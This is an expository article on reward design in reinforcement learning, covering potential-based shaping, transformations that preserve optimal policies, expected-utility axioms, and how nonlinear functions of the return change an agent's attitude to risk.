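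Grześ also found a use for the leftover term. R-max is an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and explores by assuming that anything it has not tried often enough leads to an imaginary state of the highest possible value. It therefore plans as if unknown states were end states. If those states have a potential of zero, even an informative potential elsewhere has no effect on where the agent explores. If their potentials are zero or more, the leftover term makes the agent explore the most promising ones first, and R-max keeps its theoretical guarantee. Earlier researchers thought this guarantee required potentials at least as high as the true values, but Grześ traced that requirement to a term they had mistakenly added to the formula.

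### Why no other form of bonus is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any bonus F that no choice of potentials can produce, there is an environment, made up of a transition rule and an original reward, in which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. The environment can depend on F, so anyone trying to show that a bonus is unsafe can design the environment to suit it.

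The proof by Lu and colleagues, which follows the original one, uses three states. From state 1 the agent can go straight to state 3, or go to state 2 and then to state 3, where it stays and gets nothing more. Let Δ be the total bonus on the long route minus the bonus on the direct route:

Δ = F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) − F(1, 3).

For a potential-based bonus, Δ is zero when state 3 counts as an end state. If Δ is not zero, let the original reward be Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the long one. Adding the bonuses shifts the comparison by Δ in favour of the long route, which reverses the best choice. For example, suppose a designer gives a bonus of 1 for every move to a new state, with γ = 0.9. The long route collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in bonuses and the direct route collects 1, so Δ = 0.9. If the direct route originally earns 0.45 and the long one earns nothing, the agent should take the direct route.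 With the bonuses, the direct route earns 1.45 and the long one earns 1.9, so the agent should take the long route.

A proof that a bonus misleads in some environment doesn't show that it misleads in the environment at hand. In the example with a sure 5 or a coin toss for 11, a designer might pay 0.2 extra for the safe action. No potential can produce this bonus, because both actions lead from the same state straight to the end and would get the same amount. Yet the bonus is harmless, since the gamble is still better on average, by 5.5 to 5.2, and the same is true of any bonus below 0.5. But to know that, the designer has to know the difference between the two actions' average rewards, and usually nobody does until training is over.

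Transition probabilities can also make a bonus harmless. Grześ observes that in an endless task, a bonus cannot change the best policy if its average over the possible next states is the same for every state and action. Suppose every action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A bonus of +1 for reaching one and −1 for reaching the other makes no difference, because the agent can't influence which one it reaches. If some action led to the +1 state 60 per cent of the time, the bonus would favour that action.

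Finally, a bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless for one particular original reward. In an example by Skalse and Abate, the agent earns a reward only for taking one action in one state. It gets 1 if it stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a certain other state. Swapping the two numbers is the same as adding a bonus of −0.5 for staying and 0.5 for moving, which is not potential-based. With either reward, the agent does best by taking that action as often and as early as possible, so the swap preserves the order of policies under every transition rule. Ng and colleagues' theorem still holds because it lets the original reward vary too.

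A designer can safely add a potential-based bonus without doing these calculations or knowing the transition rule or the values of actions. Because the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, it can't correct a reward whose best policy is wrong.

### More than one agent

Lu and colleagues extended both halves of the theorem to games with several players and many states. Such games usually have no single best policy, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Potential-based bonuses leave the set of equilibria unchanged, even if each player has its own potential. Any other form of bonus creates, in some games, an equilibrium that the original game lacks. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had independently published the first of these two results in 2011.

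The end-state condition matters here too. In a game that Grześ examines, the first player can secure 9 for both players or move to a state where both choose again, earning 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. No equilibrium ends with −10, because the first player could have taken the 9. But if the game stops after two moves and the −10 ending has a potential of 100, that ending is worth 90 without discounting, so a new equilibrium appears in which the players deliberately choose differently.

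### The full list for a known environment

A designer who knows the environment can make other harmless changes to the reward besides scaling and shaping. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which ones, for several definitions of harm. They were studying reward learning, in which a program infers a reward from data such as a person's behaviour. If two rewards always lead to the same behaviour, the program cannot tell them apart by watching that behaviour, so it cannot detect any difference between rewards that amounts to a harmless change.

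The following two-state example shows all of them. A generator is either off or running. When it is off, the agent can wait or press the starter, which works half the time. When it is running, the agent can let it run, which earns 3, or stop it, which earns 1 and turns it off. All other actions earn 0, γ is 0.5, and the generator is off at the start.

A generator that runs forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. Pressing the starter until the generator starts, then letting it run, is worth v = 0.5 × (½ × 6 + ½ × v), so v = 2. Waiting forever is worth 0, and pressing the starter but stopping the generator whenever it runs is worth 0.4. The best policy is therefore to start the generator and let it run. Waiting once before starting it is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 1 less than starting at once. Stopping the generator once and then restarting it is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is 4 less than letting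 it run. Nearly everything that matters here depends on these two losses.

The weakest requirement is that the set of best policies stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call a change that meets it an optimality-preserving transformation. To make one, give each state any new value Ψ(s), then set the rewards so that the average of the reward plus γΨ(next state) equals Ψ(s) for each action that was best before, and is lower for every other action. Two rewards have the same best policies exactly when one can be turned into the other this way. In the example, we can set both new values to zero, give a reward of 0 for starting and running, and give −1 for waiting and stopping. Waiting and stopping are then each worse than the best action by 1, and the best policy stays the same as long as both gaps are positive. This is not much help to designers, because they would have to know the best actions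 beforehand.

A change of this kind can still reorder the other policies. If waiting earns 0.5 instead of 0, waiting forever is worth 1, which is more than the policy that starts and stops, still worth 0.4. The loss from waiting falls to 0.5, but starting the generator and letting it run is still best.

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when one can be turned into the other through positive scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution of reward among possible next states. Redistribution means raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another, so that the action's average reward stays the same. In the example, the designer could give a reward of 4 when the starter works and −4 when it fails. The average for pressing the starter is still 0, so every policy keeps its value. Similarly, changing the coin toss rewards from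 11 for heads and 0 for tails to 5.5 for each removes the risk but keeps the average, so a standard agent values the gamble the same. The designer may also change the reward for any transition that never happens.

This leaves only a small part of the reward to affect the ranking of policies. With two states and two actions, a reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state consists of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers. Potentials account for two of them, one for each state, and redistribution accounts for four, one for each combination of state and action. The remaining two are the costs of waiting and stopping. Scaling multiplies both by the same number, so only their ratio matters. For example, every reward with positive costs in the ratio 1 to 4 ranks all policies in the same order. With n states and m actions, n(m − 1) of the n²m numbers remain.

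Skalse and colleagues found that for an agent with an entropy bonus at a fixed temperature, only shaping and redistribution leave the policy unchanged. Scaling the reward no longer does, because it has the same effect as changing the temperature. In the example, the two costs now have to be exactly 1 and 4.

If preferences over lotteries of trajectories must stay the same, scaling is again allowed but redistribution is not. The reward of 4 for a successful start and the penalty of 4 for a failed one show why. In one trajectory, the starter fails once and works the second time, and the generator then runs forever. In another, the agent waits forever. The first was originally worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and is now worth −4 + 0.5 × 4 + 1.5 = −0.5. Waiting is worth 0 under both rewards, so the preference has reversed. The ranking of policies is unaffected because the starter works or fails by chance,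 so no policy can choose between these two trajectories.

Shaping is still harmless for lotteries, provided that all possible starting states have the same potential. If the agent might start in a state with potential 0 or in one with potential 10, shaping takes 10 off every return from the second. This doesn't affect how policies compare, because a policy can't choose where it starts, but it does change how one lottery over starting states compares with another.

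The table lists one change of each kind to the generator's rewards.

| Change | Same best policy | Same ranking of policies | Same policy with an entropy bonus | Same preferences over lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double all rewards | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Add shaping, with a potential of 4 for "running" and 0 for "off" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay 4 for a successful start, charge 4 for a failed one | yes | yes | yes | no |
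| Pay 0.5 for waiting | yes | no | no | no |

Skalse and colleagues' result on lotteries also links the reward for each step to the return of the whole episode. Preferences over lotteries stay the same exactly when the new return is a positive affine transformation of the old return G, written aG + b with a > 0. Scaling the rewards produces a, and shaping produces b. Using a potential is the only way to add the same constant to the return of every conceivable trajectory from a given state. Adding a flat bonus to each episode's score is therefore the same change as shaping each step.

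### When the dynamics change

Redistribution is harmless only if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose we trained the agent in a simulator where the starter works half the time, but the real starter works a quarter of the time. In the simulator, the original rewards and the rewards of 4 and −4 have the same best policy. With the real starter, pressing until it works is worth 1.2 under the original rewards, so the agent should still press. Under the rewards of 4 and −4, each press loses 2 on average and pressing until it works is worth −2, so the best policy is to wait forever.

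Skalse and colleagues proved that a redistribution can leave every average reward unchanged under the old transition rule while producing any chosen averages under the new one, for every state and action whose probabilities differ between the two rules. This holds for any original reward and any two transition rules. For an action with two outcomes, the designer sets two rewards to hit two averages, one under each rule. This gives two equations in two unknowns, which have a solution whenever the probabilities differ.

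The difference in probabilities can be tiny. If the real starter works 49 per cent of the time instead of 50, rewards of 100 and −100 also make each press lose the agent 2 on average, so it should again wait forever. The smaller the difference, the larger the rewards have to be, so a limit on their size would limit the damage. Skalse and Abate show that without such a limit, every reward has another that ranks policies the same way in the old environment but is as far from it as possible in the new one, by their measure of distance. This is true even if the probabilities differ in only one state.

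They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives +1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives +2 for a diagonal move to the right and −1 for a straight one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1 under the second. Trying to go up or down earns an average of 0 under both. If the grid isn't slippery, the best move is right under the first reward and left under the second.

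This is a problem for a program that learns a reward from behaviour in one environment for use in another, because the behaviour doesn't determine which of these rewards is the right one. One solution is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and the action but not on the next state, which leaves nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate caution that this only helps if the true reward also has that form. The restriction also leaves some ambiguity. A designer might replace a potential-based bonus with its average over the next states and give that for the action itself. With a potential of 4 for the running generator, this gives a bonus of ½ × 0.5 × 4 = 1 for each press of the starter. With the real starter, the proper bonus averages only 0.5, so the agent gets 0.5 too much for every press. The bonus is safe only if it depends on the state that the agent actually reaches.

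Scaling and shaping with the real next state leave the best policy unchanged under any transition rule. Shaping can change it if the discount factor changes, because γ appears in the formula for the bonus. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through a halfway state, and the designer gives the halfway state a potential of 100. With γ = 0.99, the agent gets 99 for entering that state and loses 100 for leaving it one step later. The loss is worth 99 after discounting, so the bonuses cancel. If an engineer then lowers γ to 0.95 without changing the bonuses, the loss is worth only 95, and the route through the halfway state gains 4. With a potential of 10,000, it would gain 400. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference in the discount factor can reverse the best policy in this way, unless the agent's actions have no influence on where it goes. Anyone who changes the discount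 factor therefore has to recalculate the bonuses.

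## Why does passing the final score through a nonlinear function change the choice?

Skalse and colleagues' result on lotteries allows only functions of the return of the form aG + b, with a positive a. The square root does not have this form. It keeps scores in order, so an agent choosing between two certain scores still takes the higher one. But the agent's choices can change when an option is a lottery, because it then compares averages, which depend on the gaps between the numbers as well as their order.

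Economists call numbers ordinal if only their order has meaning, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them also have meaning. Only cardinal numbers can be averaged sensibly. For example, lowering the prize in the coin toss from 11 to 9 kept the outcomes in the same order but made the sure 5 the better choice.

This matters for programs that learn a reward from people's judgements. Skalse and colleagues point out that if people only say which of two definite courses of events they prefer, and never make a mistake, the program can learn only the order of their preferences, even from unlimited data.

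### Measuring preferences with lotteries

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal utilities from an agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the idea with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until they don't mind which they get. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5.

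For this to work, the person's preferences have to satisfy four axioms. Completeness means the person can compare any two lotteries, and may judge them equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

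Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate independence with an example. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana, and two coins have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. You should prefer the apple coin, however likely heads is, because the coins differ only in what heads gives you.

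The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money for nothing. If you have A and prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, a trader can charge you a small fee for each swap until you have A again. Completeness is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity is easier to accept when you consider that people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though most would say that no chance of gaining $10 is worth a risk of death.

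By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher average number. To see why the conditions are enough, let B be the best outcome and W the worst. By continuity, each outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between B and W. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching lottery between B and W without making the original lottery better or worse. Every lottery is then equivalent to some chance of getting B and otherwise getting W, and the agent prefers the higher chance of B.

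In the holiday example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is as good as a ½ × ¾ = 3/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The average utility of the first gamble is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0 = 0.375, which is also 3/8.

### Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary

The same device shows how much freedom there is in choosing the numbers. Let u be any function whose averages match the agent's choices, and let c be the chance of B that makes a lottery between B and W exactly as good as some outcome x. Because the agent is indifferent, both must have the same average:

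u(x) = c × u(B) + (1 − c) × u(W) = u(W) + [u(B) − u(W)] × c.

The number c comes from the agent's choices, not from u, so it is the same for every function that fits them. Each of these functions is therefore c multiplied by a positive number, u(B) − u(W), plus a constant, u(W). It follows that any two of them are positive affine transformations of each other. Conversely, a positive affine transformation changes every average in the same way and so keeps all preferences. (If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, every fitting function is constant, and the claim is trivial.)

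We can test a function of the score by checking whether it changes c. Take the scores 0, 5 and 11. A standard agent is indifferent between a sure 5 and a gamble that gives 11 with chance c and 0 otherwise when 11c = 5, so c is about 45 per cent. If we take square roots of the scores, the condition becomes √11 × c = √5, and c rises to about 67 per cent. A coin toss between 0 and 11 gives a 50 per cent chance of 11, so the standard agent takes the gamble and the square-root agent takes the sure 5.

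Any strictly increasing function that is not affine on the possible scores causes a reversal like this for some choice, because there is a low, a middle and a high score for which it gives a different c from the plain score. Any chance between the two values of c then makes the agents choose differently. However, many deterministic environments never offer the agent such a choice.

### The coin toss again

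A coin toss that gives 11 or 0 averages 5.5, which is more than a sure 5. If the agent instead maximizes the average square root of the score, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the coin toss is worth ½ × 3.32 + ½ × 0 = 1.66, so the agent takes the sure 5.

Squaring the scores can have the opposite effect. If we raise the safe score to 6, the gamble still averages 5.5, so a standard agent plays safe. After squaring, the sure 6 becomes 36 and the gamble averages ½ × 121 = 60.5, so the agent gambles.

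We can express these changes as certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of the coin toss is 2.75 under the square root, because √2.75 ≈ 1.66, and 7.78 under the square, because 7.78² ≈ 60.5. The table adds a function that caps the score at 9, so that an 11 counts as a 9, and 1 − e^(−0.1x), which belongs to the exponential family that economists often use to model caution.

| Function of the score | Certainty equivalent of the coin toss | Chance of 11 that matches a sure 5 | Chance of 11 that matches a sure 6 |
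|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 45% | 55% |
| Square root | 2.75 | 67% | 74% |
| Square | 7.78 | 21% | 30% |
| Cap at 9 | 4.5 | 56% | 67% |
| 1 − e^(−0.1x) | 4.06 | 59% | 68% |

The cap reverses the choice between the coin toss and a sure 5, even though it changes no score of 9 or less and is easy to mistake for a technical precaution.

### Why bending the scale makes an agent cautious

A function is concave if its graph bends downwards, so that each extra point adds less than the one before, and convex if it bends upwards. The square root, the cap and the exponential function in the table are concave, and the square is convex.

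Jensen's inequality links this shape to caution. For a concave function f and a random score X with average m, the average of f(X) is at most f(m). To prove it for a smooth f, draw the tangent to the graph at m. A concave graph never rises above its tangent, so for every score x

f(x) ≤ f(m) + f′(m)(x − m),

where f′(m) is the slope at m. Averaging both sides removes the last term, because the average of X − m is zero. With the square root and the coin toss, the average of f is 1.66, while f(5.5) is 2.35.

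The certainty equivalent is the score c for which f(c) equals the average of f(X). That average is at most f(m) and f is increasing, so c is at most m. An agent that maximises the average of a concave function of the return is therefore risk-averse on the scale of the original return. If the function is convex, the inequality reverses and the agent is risk-seeking.

The risk premium is the average minus the certainty equivalent. It is the most the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. For the square root and the coin toss, it is 5.5 − 2.75 = 2.75.

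### How much caution a function adds

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply a graph bends, but it is not a good measure of caution. Multiplying the square root by 10 makes f″ ten times larger without changing any choice. Dividing by the slope solves this, because the slope also becomes ten times larger. The result is the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion:

A(x) = −f″(x) / f′(x).

The measure of risk aversion A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), where u is the function applied to the final score x, comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow and from Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1992), a reprint of a 1964 article. A is zero or positive for a concave increasing function. It is 1/(2x) for the square root, 1/x for the logarithm, and α at every score for 1 − e^(−αx). For the square it is −1/x, and the minus sign indicates an appetite for risk.

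If the risk is small, the risk premium is about half this measure times the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. To see why, write the score as m + z, where z averages zero and has variance σ². Approximating f near m gives

average of f(m + z) ≈ f(m) + ½σ² f″(m).

If the agent gives up a sure amount π instead, its utility is f(m − π) ≈ f(m) − π f′(m). Setting the two equal gives

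π ≈ ½ A(m) σ².

Suppose an agent with a square-root utility faces an even chance of 95 or 105. The variance is 25 and A(100) = 1/200, so the approximate premium is ½ × 25/200 = 0.0625, which is correct to three decimal places. The approximation works badly for the coin toss because the possible scores are far apart compared with the average. It gives 1.375, half the true premium of 2.75.

The formula also shows that the same risk can matter more at some scores than at others. An even chance of 5 or 15 has the same variance as an even chance of 95 or 105, but the square-root agent would give up 0.67 to avoid the first gamble, over ten times what it would give up to avoid the second. An agent using 1 − e^(−αx) would give up the same amount in both cases.

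Pratt's theorem compares the caution of two agents. Suppose one agent maximises the average of u, and another maximises the average of g(u), where g is increasing and concave. Then the second agent is at least as risk-averse as the first, for every lottery. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, proves this by applying Jensen's inequality to g. If c is the first agent's certainty equivalent for a lottery and d the second's, then

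g(u(d)) = average of g(u(X)) ≤ g(average of u(X)) = g(u(c)).

Because g and u are increasing, d is at most c. Conversely, if one agent's certainty equivalent is never above the other's, its utility is a concave function of the other's, and its Arrow–Pratt measure is at least as high at every score.

The logarithm, for example, is a concave function of the square root, because log x = 2 log √x. An even chance of 4 or 16 averages 10, and its certainty equivalent is 9 with the square root and 8 with the logarithm.

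The same ranking holds for investments. Suppose an agent divides its wealth between cash and an asset that is equally likely to double or to lose 60 per cent. The asset gains 20 per cent on average, so a risk-neutral agent puts everything into it. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its wealth puts in two thirds, and one that maximizes the expected logarithm puts in one third.

The theorem applies to any starting utility u, so it also covers a return that is already a function of another quantity, such as money. If the return is the square root of money, taking its logarithm makes the agent more cautious about money than the square root alone does.

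### Attitudes that no function of the score can produce

A designer may not be able to get every reasonable attitude to risk by choosing the right curve, because a curve chosen for small risks may behave absurdly with large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an agent with a concave utility turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever its wealth, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

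With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.001x), doing nothing has a utility of 0 and the small bet has an average utility of about −0.0005, so the agent narrowly declines it. Losing 1,000 has a utility of 1 − e, or about −1.72, and no gain has a utility above 1. The large bet therefore has an average utility below −0.35, however large the possible gain.

Another obstacle is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. One version uses draws from 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between a draw in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second.

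No utility function fits both answers. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first answer means that 100u(2400) is more than 33u(2500) + 66u(2400), so 34u(2400) is more than 33u(2500). The second answer means the opposite. This pattern breaks the independence axiom, because the two choices differ only in the prize on 66 of the tickets, and within each choice that prize is the same for both options. Some theorists conclude these people are making a mistake. Others say that an outcome such as "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" is worse than plain nothing and should have its own utility.

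Some philosophers criticize expected-utility theory because it can represent caution in only one way, as concave utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who can't tolerate more than one cup of coffee with someone who enjoys every cup equally but hates to give up a guaranteed one. Both prefer one cup to an even chance of none or two. The theory must therefore assign both a concave utility for coffee, even though the second person values each cup equally.

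In the philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, the agent keeps its utility for each outcome but gives less weight to gains that come only in the better cases. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting it. If that function is the square of the chance, the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, the same as with the square root. With 100 added to both prizes, Buchak's agent values the gamble at 100 + 0.25 × 11 = 102.75, while the square-root agent values it at 105.43. So a single choice may not reveal which kind of caution an agent has.

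### When a sum of rewards is a utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility to each whole outcome, which in reinforcement learning is an entire episode. A standard agent receives a reward at each step and adds up the rewards. Bowling and colleagues worked out what further conditions a designer's preferences must meet for these sums to work as utilities.

The four axioms alone are enough to define each step's reward as the change in utility it brings. But this change may depend on everything that happened before. If utility is the square root of the score, a step that adds 4 points has a reward of 2 at the start of an episode and 0.76 when the agent already has 5 points.

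The additional axiom is called temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding a step t to the beginning of two possible futures, A and B, may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor γ(t) that depends on the step and not on the futures. Bowling and colleagues, who named the axiom, state it using lotteries because it has to be about preferences. Without discounting, it means that if A and B are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them gets the extra step.

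Setting the utility of an empty future to zero and comparing it with any other future h gives

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. Applying this repeatedly gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … if γ is the same for every step, which is the usual return. Preferences meet all five axioms exactly when such rewards and discounts exist. The rewards are then unique up to multiplication by a positive number. A constant can't be added to them freely, which agrees with the earlier finding that a constant per step favours longer or shorter episodes.

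An agent with a square-root utility breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose it has an even chance of future A, which earns 0, or future B, which earns 5, and can add a step that earns 4 to one of them. Adding the step to A gives a total of 4 or 5, and adding it to B gives a total of 0 or 9. The totals average 4.5 either way, but their square roots average 2.12 if the step is added to A and 1.5 if it is added to B, so the agent prefers to add it to the poorer future. Discounting doesn't fix this, because the axiom allows only one value of γ(t) for each step, and γ(t) would have to be 0.45 for these futures and 0.58 if B earned 12.

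Some ordinary goals also cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current step, unless the agent's record of the situation includes what it did before. Suppose a designer wants an agent that passes through two rooms to switch on the light in exactly one of them. Whether it should switch on the second light depends on whether it switched on the first.

Limits on averages violate the independence axiom instead. Suppose a robot should be as fast as possible while causing at most 1 unit of damage on average. Policy A has a speed of 1 and causes 0.5 units of damage, and policy B has a speed of 3 and causes 2 units. The designer prefers A, because B exceeds the limit. Now mix each with an even chance of standing still, which causes no damage. The mixture with B has an average speed of 1.5 and causes 1 unit of damage on average, so it is within the limit and faster than the mixture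 with A, and the designer now prefers it.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that for a broader class of rational preferences, the agent needs a multiplier at each step as well as a reward. Plain sums of rewards are enough only if the preferences also meet an additivity condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends that designers learn what the five axioms rule out, such as goals with values that can't be compared, before writing a reward function.

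### Neutral on which scale?

Every agent that meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is risk-neutral about its own utility, because it values each lottery at its average utility. It can still be risk-averse about money. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of its dollars is risk-neutral about that square root but risk-averse about dollars. Skalse and Abate also define risk aversion relative to a chosen utility. If U₂ is a concave function of U₁, an agent that maximises the average of U₂ is risk-averse with respect to U₁.

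Whether a nonlinear function helps depends on what the original numbers stand for. If they are dollars, points or seconds, there's no reason to expect their averages to match anyone's preferences about gambles, and a nonlinear function may improve the match. If the designer has already chosen the numbers so that their averages match those preferences, any nonlinear function makes the match worse.

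A common mistake is to choose the numbers by asking how satisfying each sure outcome would be. In *Expected utility* (2002), the economist John Quiggin recalls that Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases without known probabilities, warned against confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with the older idea of utility without risk. Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Allais believed that people do have strengths of preference among sure outcomes, but even if he was right, those strengths need not determine which gambles an agent should accept.

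The safer method is to ask about gambles directly. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for sequences of one and two steps. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best, then finds, for each outcome, what chance of the best would make a lottery between the best and the worst equally good. It calculates the rewards and discounts from these chances. A designer can do the same by hand for a few typical scores. In the coin-toss example, the designer would ask what chance of 11 is exactly as good as a sure 5. If the answer is 45 per cent, the plain score is right, and taking its square root adds caution the designer did not want. If the answer is 67 per cent, the square root fits this choice, and the plain score makes the agent too willing to gamble.

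## When is a nonlinear function of the final score harmless?

A nonlinear function of the score changes an agent's choices between lotteries, so it is harmless if the agent never has to accept one. Suppose the environment is deterministic, every episode starts in the same state, the agent can use any policy, and it maximises only the average, with no regulariser. Then applying any strictly increasing function f to the whole return leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) states this result for tasks with a limited number of steps.

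Let G* be the highest return that any trajectory gives. Because the environment is deterministic, the agent can get G* every time by taking that trajectory's actions in order. No policy can average more than G*, and a policy averages exactly G* only if it gets G* with probability 1. Since f is strictly increasing, no episode scores more than f(G*) after f is applied, so no policy averages more than f(G*). A policy that gets less than G* with positive probability averages less than f(G*). So the optimal policies, with or without f, are the ones that get G* with probability 1.

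In the small maze from the section on bonuses, the three routes had returns of −3, −5 and −7. Cubing them gives −27, −125 and −343, and the straight route is still best. The proof only requires f to be strictly increasing, so a very cautious agent and a reckless one would take the same route. Lazzati and Metelli want to infer people's attitudes to risk from their behaviour, but behaviour in a deterministic environment can't reveal them, because every strictly increasing utility function explains the best behaviour equally well.

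### Dropping the conditions

When outcomes are random, as in the choice between a sure 5 and a coin toss for 11, a nonlinear function of the final score can also make the best action depend on the past. Lazzati and Metelli describe a person who arrives at a choice with either nothing or €1,000 already earned. The safe option pays €50, and the risky one pays €150 or nothing. If the odds are even and the person maximises the average square root of the total, then with nothing earned the safe option is worth 7.07 and the risky one 6.12. With €1,000 earned, the safe option is worth 32.40 and the risky one 32.77, so the person should gamble. A standard agent, which maximises the average total, would gamble whatever it had already earned, because the risky option averages €75.

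Even in a deterministic environment, the result guarantees only that the best policy stays best, not that the other policies keep their order. If three buttons give scores of 0, 5 and 11 for certain, pressing the third is best under any strictly increasing function. But a policy that tosses a coin between the first and third buttons has a higher average score than one that always presses the second, and a lower average square root. Taking the square root therefore reverses the order of these two suboptimal policies, which matters if training stops before it finds the best one.

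A designer can also use this effect deliberately. A policy that gets 11 in 30 per cent of episodes and otherwise 0 averages 3.3, which is worse than a policy that always gets 5. If we square the returns, the averages become 36.3 and 25, so the first policy ranks higher. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) suggests that a risk-seeking objective may help in deterministic environments, because there an agent can repeat a trajectory that once went well. An agent that got 11 once could then get it every time. The same paper warns that seeking risk does not improve the expected return in general.

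The function must also act on the whole return. Squaring each step's reward, as in the first section, can change which route has the highest total even when nothing is random. To avoid this, a programmer can include the running total in the state and give a single reward, f(total), on the last step.

With discounting, applying a nonlinear function before the discount can change the best choice, even when nothing is random and each route has only one reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 6 one step from now is worth 5.4, so it beats a reward of 5 now. If the programmer takes the square root of the final score and the algorithm then discounts it, the later reward is worth 0.9 × 2.45 = 2.20 and the immediate one 2.24, so the choice reverses. Taking the root after discounting gives 2.32 against 2.24, which preserves the choice. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) prove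 the deterministic result for a learning rule that keeps to this order by undoing the function, discounting, and then reapplying the function.

If f is increasing but flat in places, the old optimal policies are still optimal, but others may tie with them. Pohlen and colleagues give the example of a bowling game with a single throw and the score capped at 1. Knocking down one pin then scores the same as knocking down all ten, so the agent has no reason to aim for a strike. Which of the tied throws it learns depends on chance during training.

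With a regulariser, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. In the earlier choice between two rooms, the room with ten worthless actions had an entropy bonus of about 2.3. If the other room is worth 3, the agent enters it. If we replace the rewards with their square roots, that room is worth only 1.73, and the agent enters the room with the bonus instead.

Hidden information has the same effect as chance. Suppose someone puts a prize of 11 behind one of two identical doors before the episode starts, and the agent can open one door or take a sure 5. Nothing random happens after the start, but an agent that can't see the prize faces the coin toss again. A noisy grader creates the same problem for a program that writes answers. Suppose the grader always gives a plain proof 6, but gives an ambitious proof 12 when it follows the argument and 1 when it doesn't. At even odds, the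 ambitious proof has a higher average score, 6.5, but a lower average square root, 2.23 against 2.45 for the plain proof.

In *Follow the Winners*, De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) study this question in language models trained to act as agents. Some training methods select the highest-scoring episodes in a batch and train the model to imitate them, instead of using each episode's return directly. An episode's chance of selection rises nonlinearly with its return. This is harmless if the setting is deterministic and the agent sees everything, because an episode then has only one possible return and there is nothing to average. With noise or hidden information, the same selection rule changes the agent's attitude to risk.

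De Vries and colleagues find that when a rule weights episodes by the exponential of their return, and returns are normally distributed, the certainty equivalent is the average return plus half the variance. Under this rule, an option that averages 0 with a standard deviation of 5 is worth as much as a guaranteed 12.5. They tested several methods on a choice between a best option that averaged 10 and a much noisier one that averaged 0. The exponential rule was the first to favor the noisy option. Their own method, which keeps the top few episodes of small random batches, took longer to fail, but it also ended up choosing at random when the noise was large enough.

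### One policy for many tasks

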